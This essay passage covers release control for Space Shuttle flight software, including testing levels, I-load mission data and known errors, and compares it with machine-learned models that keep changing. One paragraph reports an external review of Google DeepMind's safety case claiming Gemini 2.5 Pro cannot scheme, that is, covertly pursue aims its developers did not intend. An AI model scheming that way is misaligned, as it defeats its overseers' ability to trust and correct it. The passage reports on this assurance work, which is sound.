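# Release control for Space Shuttle flight software and for machine-learned models that keep changing

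## What does it mean to freeze, release and assure software?

Release control determines which version of a program is in use, who may change it, and what must happen before a changed version replaces it. It matters most where a failure can kill people. Engineers in those fields test one version and use the results to argue that it is safe enough, so the version in service must be the one they tested. NASA's Space Shuttle programme, which carried crews into orbit from 1981 to 2011, left an unusually full record of how to do this. Machine-learned systems get their behaviour from training on data rather than from instructions a programmer wrote, and they fit this practice poorly in several ways.

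### The Shuttle's computers

The orbiter, the winged part of the Shuttle that carried the crew, could not fly without software. *Advanced Vehicle Automation and Computers Aboard the Shuttle* (Jenkins) describes it as inherently unstable and beyond even rudimentary control without its computers. It had five identical computers (NASA, 1994). Four ran the Primary Avionics Software System (PASS), the main flight software, which IBM wrote. PASS calculated the vehicle's position, steered it from lift-off to the end of the landing roll, and monitored the other onboard systems. During ascent and re-entry, the four computers ran the same program in step, synchronising about 350 times a second according to *Architecture of the Space Shuttle Primary Avionics Software System* (Carlow). If one computer's signal failed to arrive within four milliseconds, the others voted it out, and the crew decided whether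 to switch it off.

Using four computers protects against the failure of one, but not against a mistake in the program, because all four run the same program and would go wrong together. NASA's *Space Shuttle Avionics System* gives this risk, along with the complexity of keeping the four so tightly in step, as the reason for loading the fifth computer with different software. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, wrote this backup from its own set of requirements and reused none of IBM's code. Its first version took up about 12,000 words of memory, against some 500,000 for PASS, because it did little more than bring the vehicle home safely. The crew had to switch to it by hand. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) calls the two systems "essentially independent". The qualifier is warranted because both companies programmed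 in the same language, HAL/S.

### The vocabulary of controlled change

Suppose a bakery with three shops sells one kind of loaf. The loaf's configuration is everything that defines it: the flour, quantities, rising time and oven setting. NASA (2015) defines the configuration of hardware or software as the functional or physical characteristics set out in its technical documentation. On 1 March the owner tastes a batch, signs the recipe card and files it as version 4. The card is now a baseline, meaning an approved, identified version that only a formal decision can change. The owner releases version 4 by sending copies of the card to the shops and telling them to bake from it.

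One shop's oven runs hot, so the owner approves a slip for that shop's card that takes five minutes off the baking time. The slip is a patch, a small correction to an existing release. Then in June, after complaints, the owner cuts the salt. Salt slows yeast, so the dough now rises too fast and the loaves collapse. Software engineers call this a regression, which means that a change made for another reason has broken something that used to work. To catch regressions, they rerun the old tests on the new version, including tests of things nobody meant to change.

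A software configuration includes data as well as the program. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 482/2008* (2008), a rule for air traffic software that the EU has since repealed, defined software as programs and their configuration data, which it described as data that fit a generic system to a particular use. The Shuttle had a great deal of such data. Carlow mentions a way to change the starting values of certain parameters without rebuilding the program. These values, which NASA called I-loads, let one release serve many missions.

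Frozen software can still change, but only by a step that somebody has identified, approved and tested. In the bakery, freezing version 4 stops a baker from quietly amending the card but still allows a version 5. SEBoK's *Configuration Management*, an entry in a reference work for systems engineers, describes a baseline as fixed at one point in time and generally open to change only through formal procedures, and a NASA guidebook requires a formal update whenever approved changes go in. On the Shuttle, a control board evaluated every change request and discrepancy report, and a separate group at the contractor made sure that only approved modules went into the version for delivery.

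PASS kept changing. Jenkins counts 17 interim releases between October 1977 and the version for the first flight, which IBM finished in December 1980. The software had its full set of functions after the ninth, and the other eight implemented new requirements and corrected errors. Once the Shuttle was in regular service, major releases called operational increments followed about once a year. NASA had expected to remove the backup software when the test flights ended, but kept it after concluding that the many changes still going into PASS would continue to bring a risk of unknown errors. Approval and testing reduce that risk, but NASA evidently did not believe that they eliminated it.

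### What an assurance argument ties together

An assurance argument is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Many industries call it a safety case. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* limits it to "a given application in a given operating environment", so an argument for one use does not automatically apply to another.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, divide such an argument into a claim (a statement that is either true or false), the evidence (such as test results) and the reasoning that connects them. People tend to skimp on the reasoning. Test reports alone do not make an argument because, as Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues put it, a safety argument must explain how the evidence supports the claim. That explanation always depends on assumptions.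 One is that the thing the engineers tested is the thing in use, which is so obvious that it often goes unwritten. In the bakery, the whole argument might take three lines.

- Claim: the loaf on sale is safe for people with a nut allergy.
- Evidence: in March a laboratory tested 20 loaves and found no trace of nuts.
- Assumption: the loaves on sale have the same ingredients, from the same suppliers, as those 20.

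In July the bakery switches to a cheaper mill, which also grinds almonds. The laboratory's result is still correct for the 20 loaves it tested, which had no nuts in them, but it no longer supports the claim about the bread now on the shelf. The claim may still be true, since the new flour may contain no nuts, but nobody knows. A customer with an allergy has no more reason to trust the loaf than if the laboratory had never tested anything.

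Aviation regulators state the assumption explicitly. *AMC and GM to Part-ATS* (2019), guidance for air traffic services from the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), calls for evidence and arguments to come from a known executable version of the software, a known range of configuration data, and a known set of the items and descriptions used to produce that version. The older Commission regulation listed nearly the same things and required the link between them and the evidence to hold "at all times". Because the guidance allows a range of configuration data, a provider can show that the software behaves properly across a span of values and then load different values from within that span, which is roughly what the Shuttle needed to do for each flight. EASA also accepts items and descriptions from outside the version's own production if someone can justify that they apply to it,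 so evidence from one system can support another.

A change doesn't necessarily invalidate all the earlier evidence. Changing the flour, for example, has no bearing on last year's inspection of the oven wiring. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes labelling each piece of evidence with the exact configuration that produced it, an expiry date and the parts it depends on, so that a change cancels only the evidence that depends on the changed part. The idea is sensible, though Srivastava says nobody has yet validated it in practice. It also assumes that people can list the dependencies, which they can do for bread and often can for conventional software.

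Even when everything is fixed and labelled, an assurance argument does not prove that software is free of errors. Jenkins cites an estimate that testing every possible branch of PASS would have taken 10,000 years. The first attempt to launch a Shuttle stopped about 20 minutes before lift-off because the backup computer could not synchronise with the other four. The cause was a small timing error in PASS that had survived thousands of hours of testing, and engineers later calculated that it would appear in only one launch out of 67. This is partly why the goal of an assurance argument is to show that the software is "safe enough". Freezing the software does not remove existing errors, but it ensures that what engineers have learned about the software, including its errors, still applies to the version that flies.

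### What is different about a learned model

A programmer who writes flight software turns a requirement into lines of code, and a reviewer can work back from the lines to the requirement. EASA's guidance requires this tracing. A learned model has very little to trace, because its behaviour comes from weights that nobody chose one at a time. These weights are the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a training algorithm adjusts millions or billions of them to reduce a "loss function", which measures the model's errors on its training examples. The errors seldom fall to zero, and even if they did, the model could still go wrong on an example it had never met.

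The training data is the nearest thing a machine-learned model has to a specification. If the training pictures show stop signs in sunshine and in rain, those pictures are all that anyone has specified about stop signs. No one can collect an example of every possible input, so the National Academies conclude that this specification will always be incomplete. Safety therefore depends on the model behaving sensibly in the gaps between examples, which it sometimes fails to do. Researchers found that one system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background as critical evidence for a bear. It would be hard to say which of its weights was wrong, because training had set them all and there was no list of correct values to check them against. The National Academies consider it impossible to find such gaps in large networks by inspecting the model's internals, although researchers are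 working on ways to extract explanations from them. For now, verification has to rely mostly on testing.

Engineers can still freeze a model by labeling and locking the file that holds its weights, and they can confirm years later that every bit is the same. The difficulty is knowing how far the test results for that file still apply once anything changes. A reviewer can often work out what three altered lines of code affect, but has no comparable method for a billion slightly altered weights.

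Freezing a system also requires deciding where it ends. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined Google DeepMind's published argument that its language model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. The reviewers could not tell whether the argument covered only the language model or also the tools, long-term memory and guardrails around it. They also objected to an assumption in Google DeepMind's documentation for the model, which set an alert threshold for each critical level of a dangerous capability. The documentation assumed that if a model did not reach the alert threshold, models developed before the next regular round of testing would not reach the critical level. But some of these abilities make a product more useful, so the developer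 would be working to strengthen them in the meantime. The reviewers wanted the argument to state what observed behaviour would make it invalid.

A learned system may fail to stay fixed in four ways, which do different kinds of damage to an assurance argument.

Retraining gives the model new weights, usually from new or additional data. It is hard to avoid for a system that works in the open world. In a case described by the National Academies, a car encounters an unfamiliar type of vehicle, and engineers have to collect examples of it, retrain the part that recognises objects and adjust the part that plans the car's path. In principle, release control can handle this by treating the new weights as a new release with its own tests, but it is unclear how much evidence the old tests still provide.

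A silent update is a change to a deployed system made without telling its users. Many applications run on another company's model, and Lee and colleagues point out that such models may change without notice, which undermines the assumption that an assured configuration stays frozen after certification. When the model changes, the application's assurance argument no longer holds, but the application's owner still believes it because nobody has told them about the change.

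Continual learning means that a system keeps learning after deployment, so its behaviour changes without a separate release. A baseline is a configuration at one point in time. If the weights change while the system is working, the version engineers tested in the morning may no longer exist by the afternoon, and there is no obvious time to test again.

The remaining way involves no change to the model. The weights stay the same, but the same input sent twice gets two different answers. The file is frozen, yet a single passed test does not settle what will happen on the next run. The evidence has to be a rate over many runs, and the claim has to be about how often the system does the right thing, rather than that it always will.

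## How was a Shuttle software release built, tested and frozen?

NASA received a new operational increment of PASS about once a year, but each one took about three years to go from an engineer's idea to flight, so the contractor always had several in progress. The contractor was first IBM, then Loral, Lockheed Martin, and finally United Space Alliance, the company that ran Shuttle operations for NASA.

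Ogletree (2001), a lead tester who had worked on PASS for 18 years, describes the schedule in *Space Shuttle GPCF*. In the requirements phase, which took about nine months, an engineer proposed a change, NASA approved the idea, and the engineer wrote detailed requirements that the other specialists had to accept before NASA gave its final approval. Programmers then spent about ten months designing and writing the code and running the first tests on it, and a separate group spent eight months verifying it. Reconfiguration, which fitted the release to particular missions, took another nine months, for a total of about 36 months.

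In 1993 the National Research Council gave a figure of 28 months. Its report reprints a 1991 NASA requirements document that breaks down the shorter figure, and the two schedules are the same for every step after programming.

| Phase | NASA's schedule, 1991 (months) | Contractor's schedule, 2001 (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 3 | 9 |
| Development | 8 | 10 |
| Verification | 8 | 8 |
| Reconfiguration | 9 | 9 |
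| Total | 28 | 36 |

NASA's first phase starts once the specialists have defined a requirement. Ogletree's starts earlier, with the idea, which probably explains most of the six extra months. The two extra months of development are harder to explain, but the work may have slowed over the decade, or Ogletree may have drawn the line between phases slightly differently.

Several increments were in progress at once. In the 1991 schedule, all the approved changes were combined into one version after about eight months of development, and formal verification began. That version was normally also the starting point for the next increment, so programmers were building on code that still had eight months of verification ahead of it. Any error found in those months presumably had to be fixed in both releases.

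### How a change got in

Anyone in the flight software community who wanted PASS to do something new filed a change request, and anyone who found an error filed a discrepancy report. Both went to the weekly meeting of the Shuttle Avionics Software Control Board, where NASA's safety office had a vote.

The NASA document that the National Research Council reprinted describes how the board chose the contents of a release. NASA grouped change requests into packages with a common goal, such as helping the crew survive more kinds of engine failure. The board ranked the packages, and a more senior board confirmed the ranking. The developer then estimated how much memory and labour each change would take. Programmers, testers and often the author of the requirement met to make sure they all understood it the same way. The board weighed the benefit of each change against the risk of making it before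 setting the baseline for the release.

The board could respond to a discrepancy report by ordering a correction, waiving the error, or issuing a note telling users how to handle it. It kept making these decisions right up to the flight. Because some errors were waived or covered by a note instead of corrected, a frozen release could contain errors that everybody on the board knew about.

### How the release came together

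IBM kept programmers apart from the people who assembled releases and the people who tested them. Programmers presented the design of each change, and then its code, to other programmers at meetings run by a peer rather than a manager. Once a change had passed these inspections and its first tests, the build group could add it to the next load, a complete version of the software that contained the previous load plus the newly finished changes.

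The contractor's database recorded the date of every change, the reason for it and the lines it affected. According to the National Research Council's *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996), the database also recorded how long each fault had existed and why nobody had caught it sooner.

Testing went by numbered levels, although neither Ogletree nor NASA's document mentions a Level 5.

| Level | Who tested | What they tested |
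|---|---|---|
| 1 | Programmers | Equations, logic paths and ranges of values within a unit |
| 2 | Programmers | Connections between units |
| 3 and 4 | The development contractor | Each new load, with a standard set of system tests |
| 6 | A separate verification group at the contractor | Each changed function, against its requirements |
| 7 | A separate performance group at the contractor | The whole release, in simulated mission conditions |
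| 8 | The operations contractor and, separately, IBM | The release as set up for one mission |

Level 6 was the closest examination a change received. Testers had to show that every segment of every changed line had run, so they needed to know the code almost as well as the programmers did. They ran an unaltered copy of the software on real flight computers. A change stayed open until the testers' peers and NASA had reviewed the results and someone had signed a form to close it.

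### Changed code counts as untested

Level 6 testers treated any changed software as untested, even if the programmers had already tested it. They did not retest unchanged functions, which had passed in an earlier release and were covered by regression tests at other test levels. If an increment altered 3% of the code, that 3% got intensive testing and the rest got much less.

The contractor had little choice, because computer time was scarce. Orr (2015), in *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors*, recalls retesting one piece of calibration software just before the first flight. The test took 18 hours on a flight-type computer, and Orr, then a PASS tester, had three hours each weekend, so a single run took six or seven weeks. Until the fleet finished moving to new computers in 1991, the laboratory could run only three single-computer tests at once, or one test with three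 computers working together.

The rule relies on engineers being able to tell which functions a change affects. This is harder than finding which lines have changed, because functions may share memory, compete for processor time or depend on running in a certain order. Changing one function can therefore alter what another does, even if the other's code stays the same. The National Research Council recounts that Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the loss of the Shuttle Challenger, warned of these "mutual subtle influences" when NASA managers suggested cutting back on expensive tests.

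Orr's records include a case of this. Since before the first flight, one routine had used a shared value and left it at zero instead of restoring it. This did no harm, because the routine could never run while another task was waiting to use the value. Then the second operational increment changed the order in which the computers handled such tasks, to make the timing of their input and output steadier, and the routine could now run while another task was waiting. If certain hardware faults happened at the same time, two status records that should have matched would disagree, and the affected computers would stop working. The mistake was old and the code around it had already passed its tests, so under the rule nobody had a reason to recheck it. The software flew with this fault from STS-9 onwards, until a session in the crew training simulator exposed it in October 1986.

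Another error survived a later revision in much the same way. Programmers changed the conditions under which a block of guidance code would run. They might have noticed a mistake inside the block then, but Orr notes that the block itself "remained unchanged". The mistake was found only in 1987, when new mission values allowed the faulty code to run.

Tests that ran every changed line could still miss an error. In a 1983 release, a programmer left out two statements that should have stopped the software from acting on an invalid crew entry. Unit testers exercised both paths through the code, and the verification group confirmed that the correct error message appeared on the display. Nobody looked outside the module, where the same code was overwriting tables that the operating system needed. IBM's developers found the error in April 1986.

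### After delivery

After the contractor delivered a fixed base, corrections kept arriving as patches. A separate operations contractor, run by Rockwell, combined the base with these patches and the data for each mission. NASA engineers reviewed the patches through Level 6 and 7 testing, as they did the changes in the main release.

IBM then built the same PASS load independently and compared its version with the operations contractor's, bit by bit. Rockwell's team did the same for the backup software. This would catch a missing patch or a wrong file on either side, but not a mistake in an approved input that both sides had used. It might well miss an error in the build tools, because the operations contractor got those tools from the development contractors. The programs for building, testing and simulating PASS ran to 1.4 million lines, more than three times the size of PASS. The National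 Research Council points out that errors in these programs could hide faults in the flight software or introduce new ones.

Five days before each launch, both contractors compared the orbiter's memory tapes with their own builds, and they had to explain every difference before NASA would authorise the flight. This comparison checked that the software in use was the software engineers had tested, which is usually an unwritten assumption.

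### The error record

According to Ogletree, a typical increment changed 2 to 3% of the code, and the modified code averaged fewer than 0.1 defects per thousand lines over the five years to 2001. PASS had about 420,000 lines, so this comes to roughly one defect per release, or fewer. But the rate includes only defects that have been found, and errors in PASS could stay hidden for many years. When Challenger and its crew were lost in January 1986, in an accident unrelated to software, PASS still contained more than 300 errors that people would discover over the next 25 years. Orr takes this count from *The Legacy of Space Shuttle Flight Software* (Hickey, Klausman and colleagues, 2011), which Orr co-wrote.

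Few of those errors were dangerous. Orr counts 17 released code errors of severity 1 from 1981 on, meaning errors that could cause loss of control, an explosion or another hazard, however unlikely the circumstances. "Released" means that the contractor had handed the software over for laboratory testing and crew training, which sometimes happened before verification was complete. The PASS team found ten of the 17, four turned up in the crew simulator and two in an avionics laboratory, and a NASA subcontractor found one by reading the code. Seven never flew, an eighth was aboard only for a launch attempt that ended on the pad, and three flew in dormant code. The other six flew in live code. The count excludes errors that could do the same damage only if the crew departed from reasonable procedures, or if more things failed than the design had to tolerate.

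Nobody discovered any of the 17 errors in flight, but several needed circumstances that never arose. One could have left the steering jets without propellant, and switching to the backup software would not have helped. It was aboard 24 missions, from the first flight to Challenger's last, but it could do harm only if a second main engine failed during a particular second and a half in certain emergencies. The absence of harm on those missions was therefore almost no evidence that the code was right.

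IBM had searched for errors of this type. In September 1981, all four primary computers froze while a crew training for the second mission simulated an emergency landing in Spain. Code that needed several passes to finish had started again before it was done. According to the National Research Council, the contractor came to respond to every fault by removing it, finding its cause, repairing the step in the process that let it through, and looking for similar faults elsewhere. IBM looked through PASS for other multi-pass code and should have caught the propellant error, but an analyst apparently considered the variable involved and dismissed it. IBM found the error in 1986, while preparing a change for the newer computers.

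People who worked on the programme compiled all of these figures. Ogletree and Orr both worked for the contractor, and Orr presented *Space Shuttle Program Primary Avionics Software System (PASS) Success Legacy* in 2010 as an employee of United Space Alliance. They knew the records better than any outsider could, but they were judging their own work. Orr did publish the worst errors in detail so that designers of later spacecraft could learn from them.

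The closest thing to an outside opinion comes from a National Research Council committee, which in 1993 called the software and the procedures behind it "in the main, excellent". Its one major disagreement with NASA was over a plan to drop the company that independently checked the developers' work. This would have saved $3.2 million of the roughly $100 million NASA spent each year on developing and checking the software. The committee concluded that the process was not adequate without the independent check, and NASA kept it.

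### A fault that came from many changes

STS-41D, the first mission of the orbiter Discovery, came within seconds of flying with a severity-1 software error. On 26 June 1984, the onboard computers halted the countdown because of a faulty engine, according to NASA's *STS-41D and the First Space Shuttle Launch Pad Abort*. Orr estimated that the software aboard that day had a one-in-six chance of mistiming some of the most important ascent commands.

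PASS sent these commands to the master events controller, the device that separated the booster rockets and the external fuel tank from the orbiter. Each separation needed an "arm" command and then a "fire" command. If two particular software modules ran in the same fast computing cycle, the second command came late. After a failed booster separation, the crew would have had only about four seconds to switch to the backup software before PASS cut the power to the boosters.

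The timing problem was reported in July, but engineers believed that the controller would work anyway. A hardware test in late August, hours before the planned launch, showed that it would not. NASA stopped the preparations, programmers wrote a patch, and Discovery lifted off on 30 August. Orr counts this as a two-day delay from 28 August, but Spaceline's *STS-41D Fact Sheet* dates the postponed attempt to 29 August.

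Orr attributes the error to the accumulation of changes since the first flight. A process that examines changes one at a time has difficulty catching this kind of error, because each change may meet its requirement while the load as a whole gradually runs out of slack. Tests of the complete load are the natural place to catch it, but they need many repetitions. If a fault appears in one run out of six, five independent runs still have a 40% chance of missing it. Even a run that produced the error might not have looked like a failure while everyone believed that the hardware could tolerate the delay.

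### A change too large for the process

The National Research Council explains that it would have taken far longer than the software's whole life to show by testing alone that PASS failed no more than once in ten million hours, so the contractor relied on statistics about its process. If a team's past releases had very few defects and it keeps working the same way, its next release should have very few too. This reasoning holds only if the next change resembles the earlier ones.

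In November 1999, NASA approved a change to PASS called the payload command filter, which would let customers write software for their own payloads and run it on a laptop. Laptops did not have to meet the Shuttle's reliability standards, so PASS would check any hazardous command before passing it on. The code was at least twice the size of any change in 13 years to the part of PASS that managed payloads and onboard systems. By one standard measure, its main module was three times as complex as the most complex module already in PASS.

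Ogletree describes what went wrong. The requirements allowed for 31 laptops, although the first user would probably need only one, and kept growing for four months before approval. Two displays that should have worked alike came to work differently, so testers needed a separate scheme for each. The main program was too big for its storage block on the orbiter, and programmers had to split it up. The size of the change also exposed limits in the compiler and in the tool that analysed paths through the code. The process didn't require a wider design review for a large new function, presumably because small changes had seldom needed one.

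More errors than expected reached the verification group. The project finished two months after its promised delivery date of February 2001, partly because managers chose to delay delivery rather than shorten testing. Ogletree regards this as one of their best decisions. The number of errors stayed close to the contractor's statistical projections, which suggests that some of its methods still worked on a change of this size. But no mission had used the filter when Ogletree wrote, and Ogletree did not claim to know whether the verification process had coped with the load or had missed errors because it was overloaded.

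## How was the frozen software set up for each flight?

A newly delivered operational increment contained the equations for steering a Shuttle into orbit, but it could not be used for a mission until it had data on that flight's orbit, payload and vehicle weight. The operations contractor added these data during reconfiguration, the last stage of the release cycle.

The National Research Council lists four additions: I-loads, payload data, late patches, and telemetry formats, which set out how the orbiter arranged its measurements for transmission to the ground. The contractor combined them with PASS, the backup software and the main engine controllers' software into a single mass-memory load. This load was the complete contents of the magnetic tapes from which the orbiter's computers read their programs. The crew simulator, the avionics laboratory and the launch site received copies.

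The I-loads were starting values for each flight, such as the planned ascent and descent paths, the winds, the mass of the payload and the quirks of the particular orbiter. According to the Council, they were not strictly part of the flight software, although the software would not run properly without them. Level 6 testers concentrated on changed code, and a new I-load changed no code, so new values got their main test at Level 8, when the contractors ran the load for the whole mission. Yet a new value can make a computer take a path through the code that it has seldom or never taken, which is how the old guidance error of 1987 came to light.

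### Ten thousand values

Each flight needed about 10,050 I-loads, according to *Space Shuttle Ascent Flight Design Process* (2011), by Picka of United Space Alliance and Glenn of NASA. Their ascent design team was responsible for only about 1,650 of the values, or 16%, but these made up a large share of the trajectory values that differed from one mission to the next. The Shuttle flew to different orbits with different payloads and amounts of propellant, and any of these could change the best ascent trajectory.

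The team had about seven weeks to choose and check its values, and the rest of the flight preparation had to wait for the team. The work followed a fixed order because some values depended on others. Engineers first designed the normal ascent. They then worked on the aborts that would save both crew and orbiter, simulating large numbers of ascents and varying which engines failed and when, and where the orbiter would try to land. Next, they checked some of the more severe emergencies. They set the values for the cockpit displays last.

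Some I-loads were calculated from other I-loads before loading. This reduced the onboard code, but each calculated I-load needed extra audits and made patches harder to verify. Picka and Glenn advise future programmes to avoid the practice.

Every I-load had an owner, whom NASA's 1991 requirements, reprinted by the National Research Council, required to audit its values before approval and again after the contractor had built the final load. The software control board approved changes to both mission data and code. The contractor built each mission's load twice, about 161 and 77 days before launch. The Level 8 tests used the second build, which contained the mission's own I-loads. NASA reviewed any open software problems about three weeks before the flight.

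### Approving the values later

Under the older schedule, the ascent team submitted its values 233 days before launch, and NASA approved them at 210 days. The values had to be ready this early because the crew and flight controllers began training 126 days before launch, using simulators set up with the same data. In the months before launch, payload weights changed and launch dates slipped, so engineers often had to redo work they had already delivered.

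In 1998 NASA began trying to make its flight preparation more flexible. Flights to the International Space Station resembled one another, so crews could do most of their training on a standard set of values while NASA was still planning the actual mission. This allowed the ascent team to start its design 110 days later than before.

| Milestone | Older schedule (days before launch) | Space station schedule (days before launch) |
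|---|---|---|
| Mission and vehicle data delivered | 303 | 198 |
| Ground rules agreed, design starts | 288 | 178 |
| I-loads submitted | 233 | 128 |
| I-loads approved | 210 | 105 |
| Simulator and Mission Control ready for mission training | 126 | 28 |

NASA moved the approval step but kept the time between submission and approval at 23 days. The change cut the time crews had to train with their own mission's data from 18 weeks to four.

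The team also cut its design time from seven weeks to five or less. It started from suitable existing values instead of working everything out from scratch, ran more simulations in parallel, and removed hand-offs and quality checks that it considered redundant. Picka and Glenn give no error counts from before and after these changes, so it is hard to tell whether all of those checks were redundant.

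### Patch or uplink

Flight details could still change after approval, no matter how late it came. A payload might turn out heavier than planned, or a launch might slip into a new calendar year, which changed the date-dependent guidance values.

For most of the programme, the usual remedy was an I-load patch. The ascent team formally submitted the new values, and other engineers verified them independently. The software organisation then built a new version of the flight's software, called a complementary load, and tested it in both the software production facility and the avionics laboratory. This process was slow and expensive, but it tested the new values together with the program that would use them.

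Each new build also risked leaving something out. Before STS-29, the operations contractor sent the launch site a complementary load that lacked two patches to the engine software. IBM found the omission by comparing the load with its own parallel build, but NASA had already authorised the release because its procedure did not require waiting for IBM's result. NASA told its safety advisers that it had since changed the procedure so that no load could go out until the parallel build team had reported on the bit-by-bit comparison.

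The other route was an uplink, which sent new values over a data link to the computers of a Shuttle already on the launch pad. These overwrote the values in memory, so nobody had to build a new load. Each value changed this way needed support in the onboard and ground software, so for more than half of the programme only a few values could be changed. These were mainly the steering and throttle settings for about the first two minutes of flight, the measured winds, and the targets for reaching the right orbit.

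NASA lengthened the list in three operational increments, using its slow process for changing code to make the data quicker to change. OI-26 let the Shuttle fire its smaller orbital manoeuvring engines in the later part of the ascent for extra performance, and let controllers uplink the length of those burns. OI-28 added the vehicle masses used by the guidance program, main engine throttle limits, and values that controlled how the orbiter dumped propellant during certain aborts. OI-29, first used on STS-110 in April 2002, added the speed and angle of flight at which the main engines should shut down, along with other important abort settings.

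The longer list let engineers keep track of changes to a mission and deal with them together in a late design cycle, which began 30 days before launch. Previously, they had assessed each change as NASA approved it and prepared a patch if they found a problem. The ascent team now had two weeks to redesign the uplinkable values. In the last two weeks, a separate organisation verified them and NASA held its final reviews. According to Picka and Glenn, the new schedule arrived just as unplanned patches to the ascent values were peaking in 2001.

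An uplinked value didn't go through the build and laboratory tests that a patch did. Its safety depended more on engineers first showing that the vehicle and its software would behave properly across a range of values, then checking that the new value was within that range. EASA's guidance for air traffic software allows the same kind of argument. The argument depends on the limits being right, and Picka and Glenn recommend testing the automatic checks on I-loads over the full range of the vehicle's possible operating conditions.

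### Values chosen on launch day

The last changes came a few hours before lift-off, to account for the wind. Until the boosters separated, the Shuttle followed a prepared table of steering commands instead of calculating its own best path. A table designed for average winds could put too much stress on the structure when the winds differed. Harrington (2010), in *Space Shuttle Day-of-Launch Trajectory Design and Verification*, estimated that in February a trajectory designed for average winds would have been acceptable on only about 30% of days. Redesigning the trajectory on launch day raised this to 90%.

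*Space Shuttle Day-of-Launch Trajectory Design Operations*, a later paper by Harrington, Picka and Cordova (2011), describes the procedure. The Air Force released a series of weather balloons near the launch site, each of which took about 65 minutes to reach the necessary height. Engineers normally based the trajectory design on measurements from the balloon released four hours and 50 minutes before launch. They calculated 85 parameters, including the steering and throttle tables and a simple table of winds, and ran the result through a more detailed simulation.

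Each Shuttle launch had to satisfy about 150 rules. Some protected the vehicle's structure, and others checked that the new steering and wind tables stayed within the range engineers had used to certify the vehicle. Managers could grant an exception if they had good reason to think the flight would still be safe, but exceptions to the more important rules needed approval from more senior managers.

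A second team, with its own managers and offices, checked the design. It received the balloon data directly and used software that its own programmers had written. The two teams' safety margins had to agree within set tolerances. But both teams had written their software to the same requirements, so any necessary rule missing from the requirements would be missing from both programs. A similar gap came to light after the loss of Columbia in 2003, when investigators reconstructing its launch found that the load on a booster strut had come close to its certified limit as the Shuttle rolled onto its heading. NASA then added a launch-day rule for that manoeuvre.

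About two hours before launch, the team froze the design. Flight controllers combined the new values with those from the late design cycle, which they had received 15 days before launch, and uplinked both sets about 90 minutes before lift-off. They then read back the computers' memory and compared it with the originals. This check was needed because the comparison of the orbiter's tapes had taken place five days before launch, when the new values did not yet exist. The independent team had checked the design but did not receive a copy of the readback, so it could not confirm that the right numbers were on board.

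After the freeze, the values could not change, even if wind data from a later balloon supported a better set. The system allowed only one set per launch attempt. Engineers kept testing the frozen design against newer winds, and NASA postponed the launch if the design broke a limit. To allow for changes in the wind after the last full check, engineers studied 1,000 pairs of earlier wind measurements, taken either about two or about three and a half hours apart, and set a margin intended to keep the vehicle within its limits 99% of the time.

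Some uplinked values, such as those for landing sites, were lost when the computers switched from the ascent software to the re-entry software, presumably because the new program was loaded from the tapes with its old values. NASA kept the idea despite this limitation. *Space Launch System Day of Launch Loads for Artemis I* describes a launch-day update process for the rocket that first flew in November 2022.

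### What the 1993 review left out

As with the code, nearly everything known about these controls comes from people who designed or ran them. According to a footnote in its report, the National Research Council's 1993 committee did not consider how I-loads were "determined, controlled, tested, or assured". The committee's task seems to have included this mission data, however, since the National Academies describe it as running from the first definition of requirements to "final machine loading".

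The committee's praise for the software process is therefore not evidence that the I-loads were managed well or badly. The report reprints NASA's requirement for owners to audit their values, but that doesn't show how well the audits worked. The review also came several years before the station schedule, the longer uplink list and the late design cycle, so even a thorough study of I-loads in 1993 would not have covered how NASA handled them in the last decade of flights.

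Picka and Glenn credit their own team with "outstanding quality". They describe a system for reporting mistakes that recorded hundreds of problems across flight design over the years, only a handful of them serious, and they believe that fixing small problems early prevented large ones. This is encouraging, but they don't say how many of the problems were wrong I-loads, or how many wrong values got past approval. Ogletree gave a defect rate for the code and Orr listed its worst errors, but Picka and Glenn give no equivalent for the data.

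Harrington and colleagues report that 66 consecutive launches used the launch-day process successfully, but this is limited evidence that the process was reliable. A process that failed an average of once in every 50 launches would still have about a one-in-four chance of getting through 66 without a failure. Many of the abort values also had no effect on a normal flight, so a successful mission did not test them.

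Comparing two builds could not reveal a wrong value that NASA had approved for both, so catching one depended on the owners' audits, the limit checks and the mission tests. The committee had not examined how well any of these worked for I-loads.

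## How has wrong mission data defeated tested rocket and Shuttle software?

Three of the dangerous errors in Orr's record of the Shuttle's software involved mission data. Each could have destroyed an orbiter in certain emergencies, and all three were found in the crew simulator. Other rocket programmes discovered such errors in flight. Between 1999 and 2018, wrong data, or old code that could not handle valid data, ruined three satellite launches and sent the satellites from a fourth into the wrong orbit.

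### Three Shuttle errors

While preparing the software for STS-5 in 1982, programmers turned a fixed number in PASS into an I-load. PASS used this number as a limit after several main engines had failed. In that emergency, the orbiter would get rid of propellant by firing 20 of its steering jets, fed from the tanks of its larger manoeuvring engines. Once the orbiter met enough air to push its acceleration above 0.05 g, a twentieth of normal gravity, PASS had to stop the firing and close the connection between the tanks and the jets.

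The written requirement gave the limit in feet per second squared, but the program worked in g. One g is about 32.2 feet per second squared, so the two numbers are related like this:

0.05 × 32.2 = 1.61

Nobody converted the mission value of 1.61 to g, so PASS applied a limit of 1.61 g, which was 32.2 times too high. During crew training on 7 October 1982, the jets kept firing when they should have stopped, and a test in the avionics laboratory showed the same fault the next day. According to Orr, this would have happened every time the orbiter dumped propellant in this way. It would have left the jets with no fuel supply, and switching to the backup software would not have helped. The contractor had inspected the code but released the change without testing it, perhaps because the change was, in Orr's words, "ultra simple".

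The next error was in data that PASS sent to the backup computer before launch, which included late adjustments for the wind. Four of these adjustments were the slopes and intercepts of straight lines used to correct the vehicle's pitch. PASS sent the correct values, but in the reverse of the order that the backup software expected. For example, suppose a line has an intercept of 2 and a slope of 0.1. Its value 10 units along is 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 3, but swapping the two numbers gives 0.1 + 2 × 10 = 20.1.

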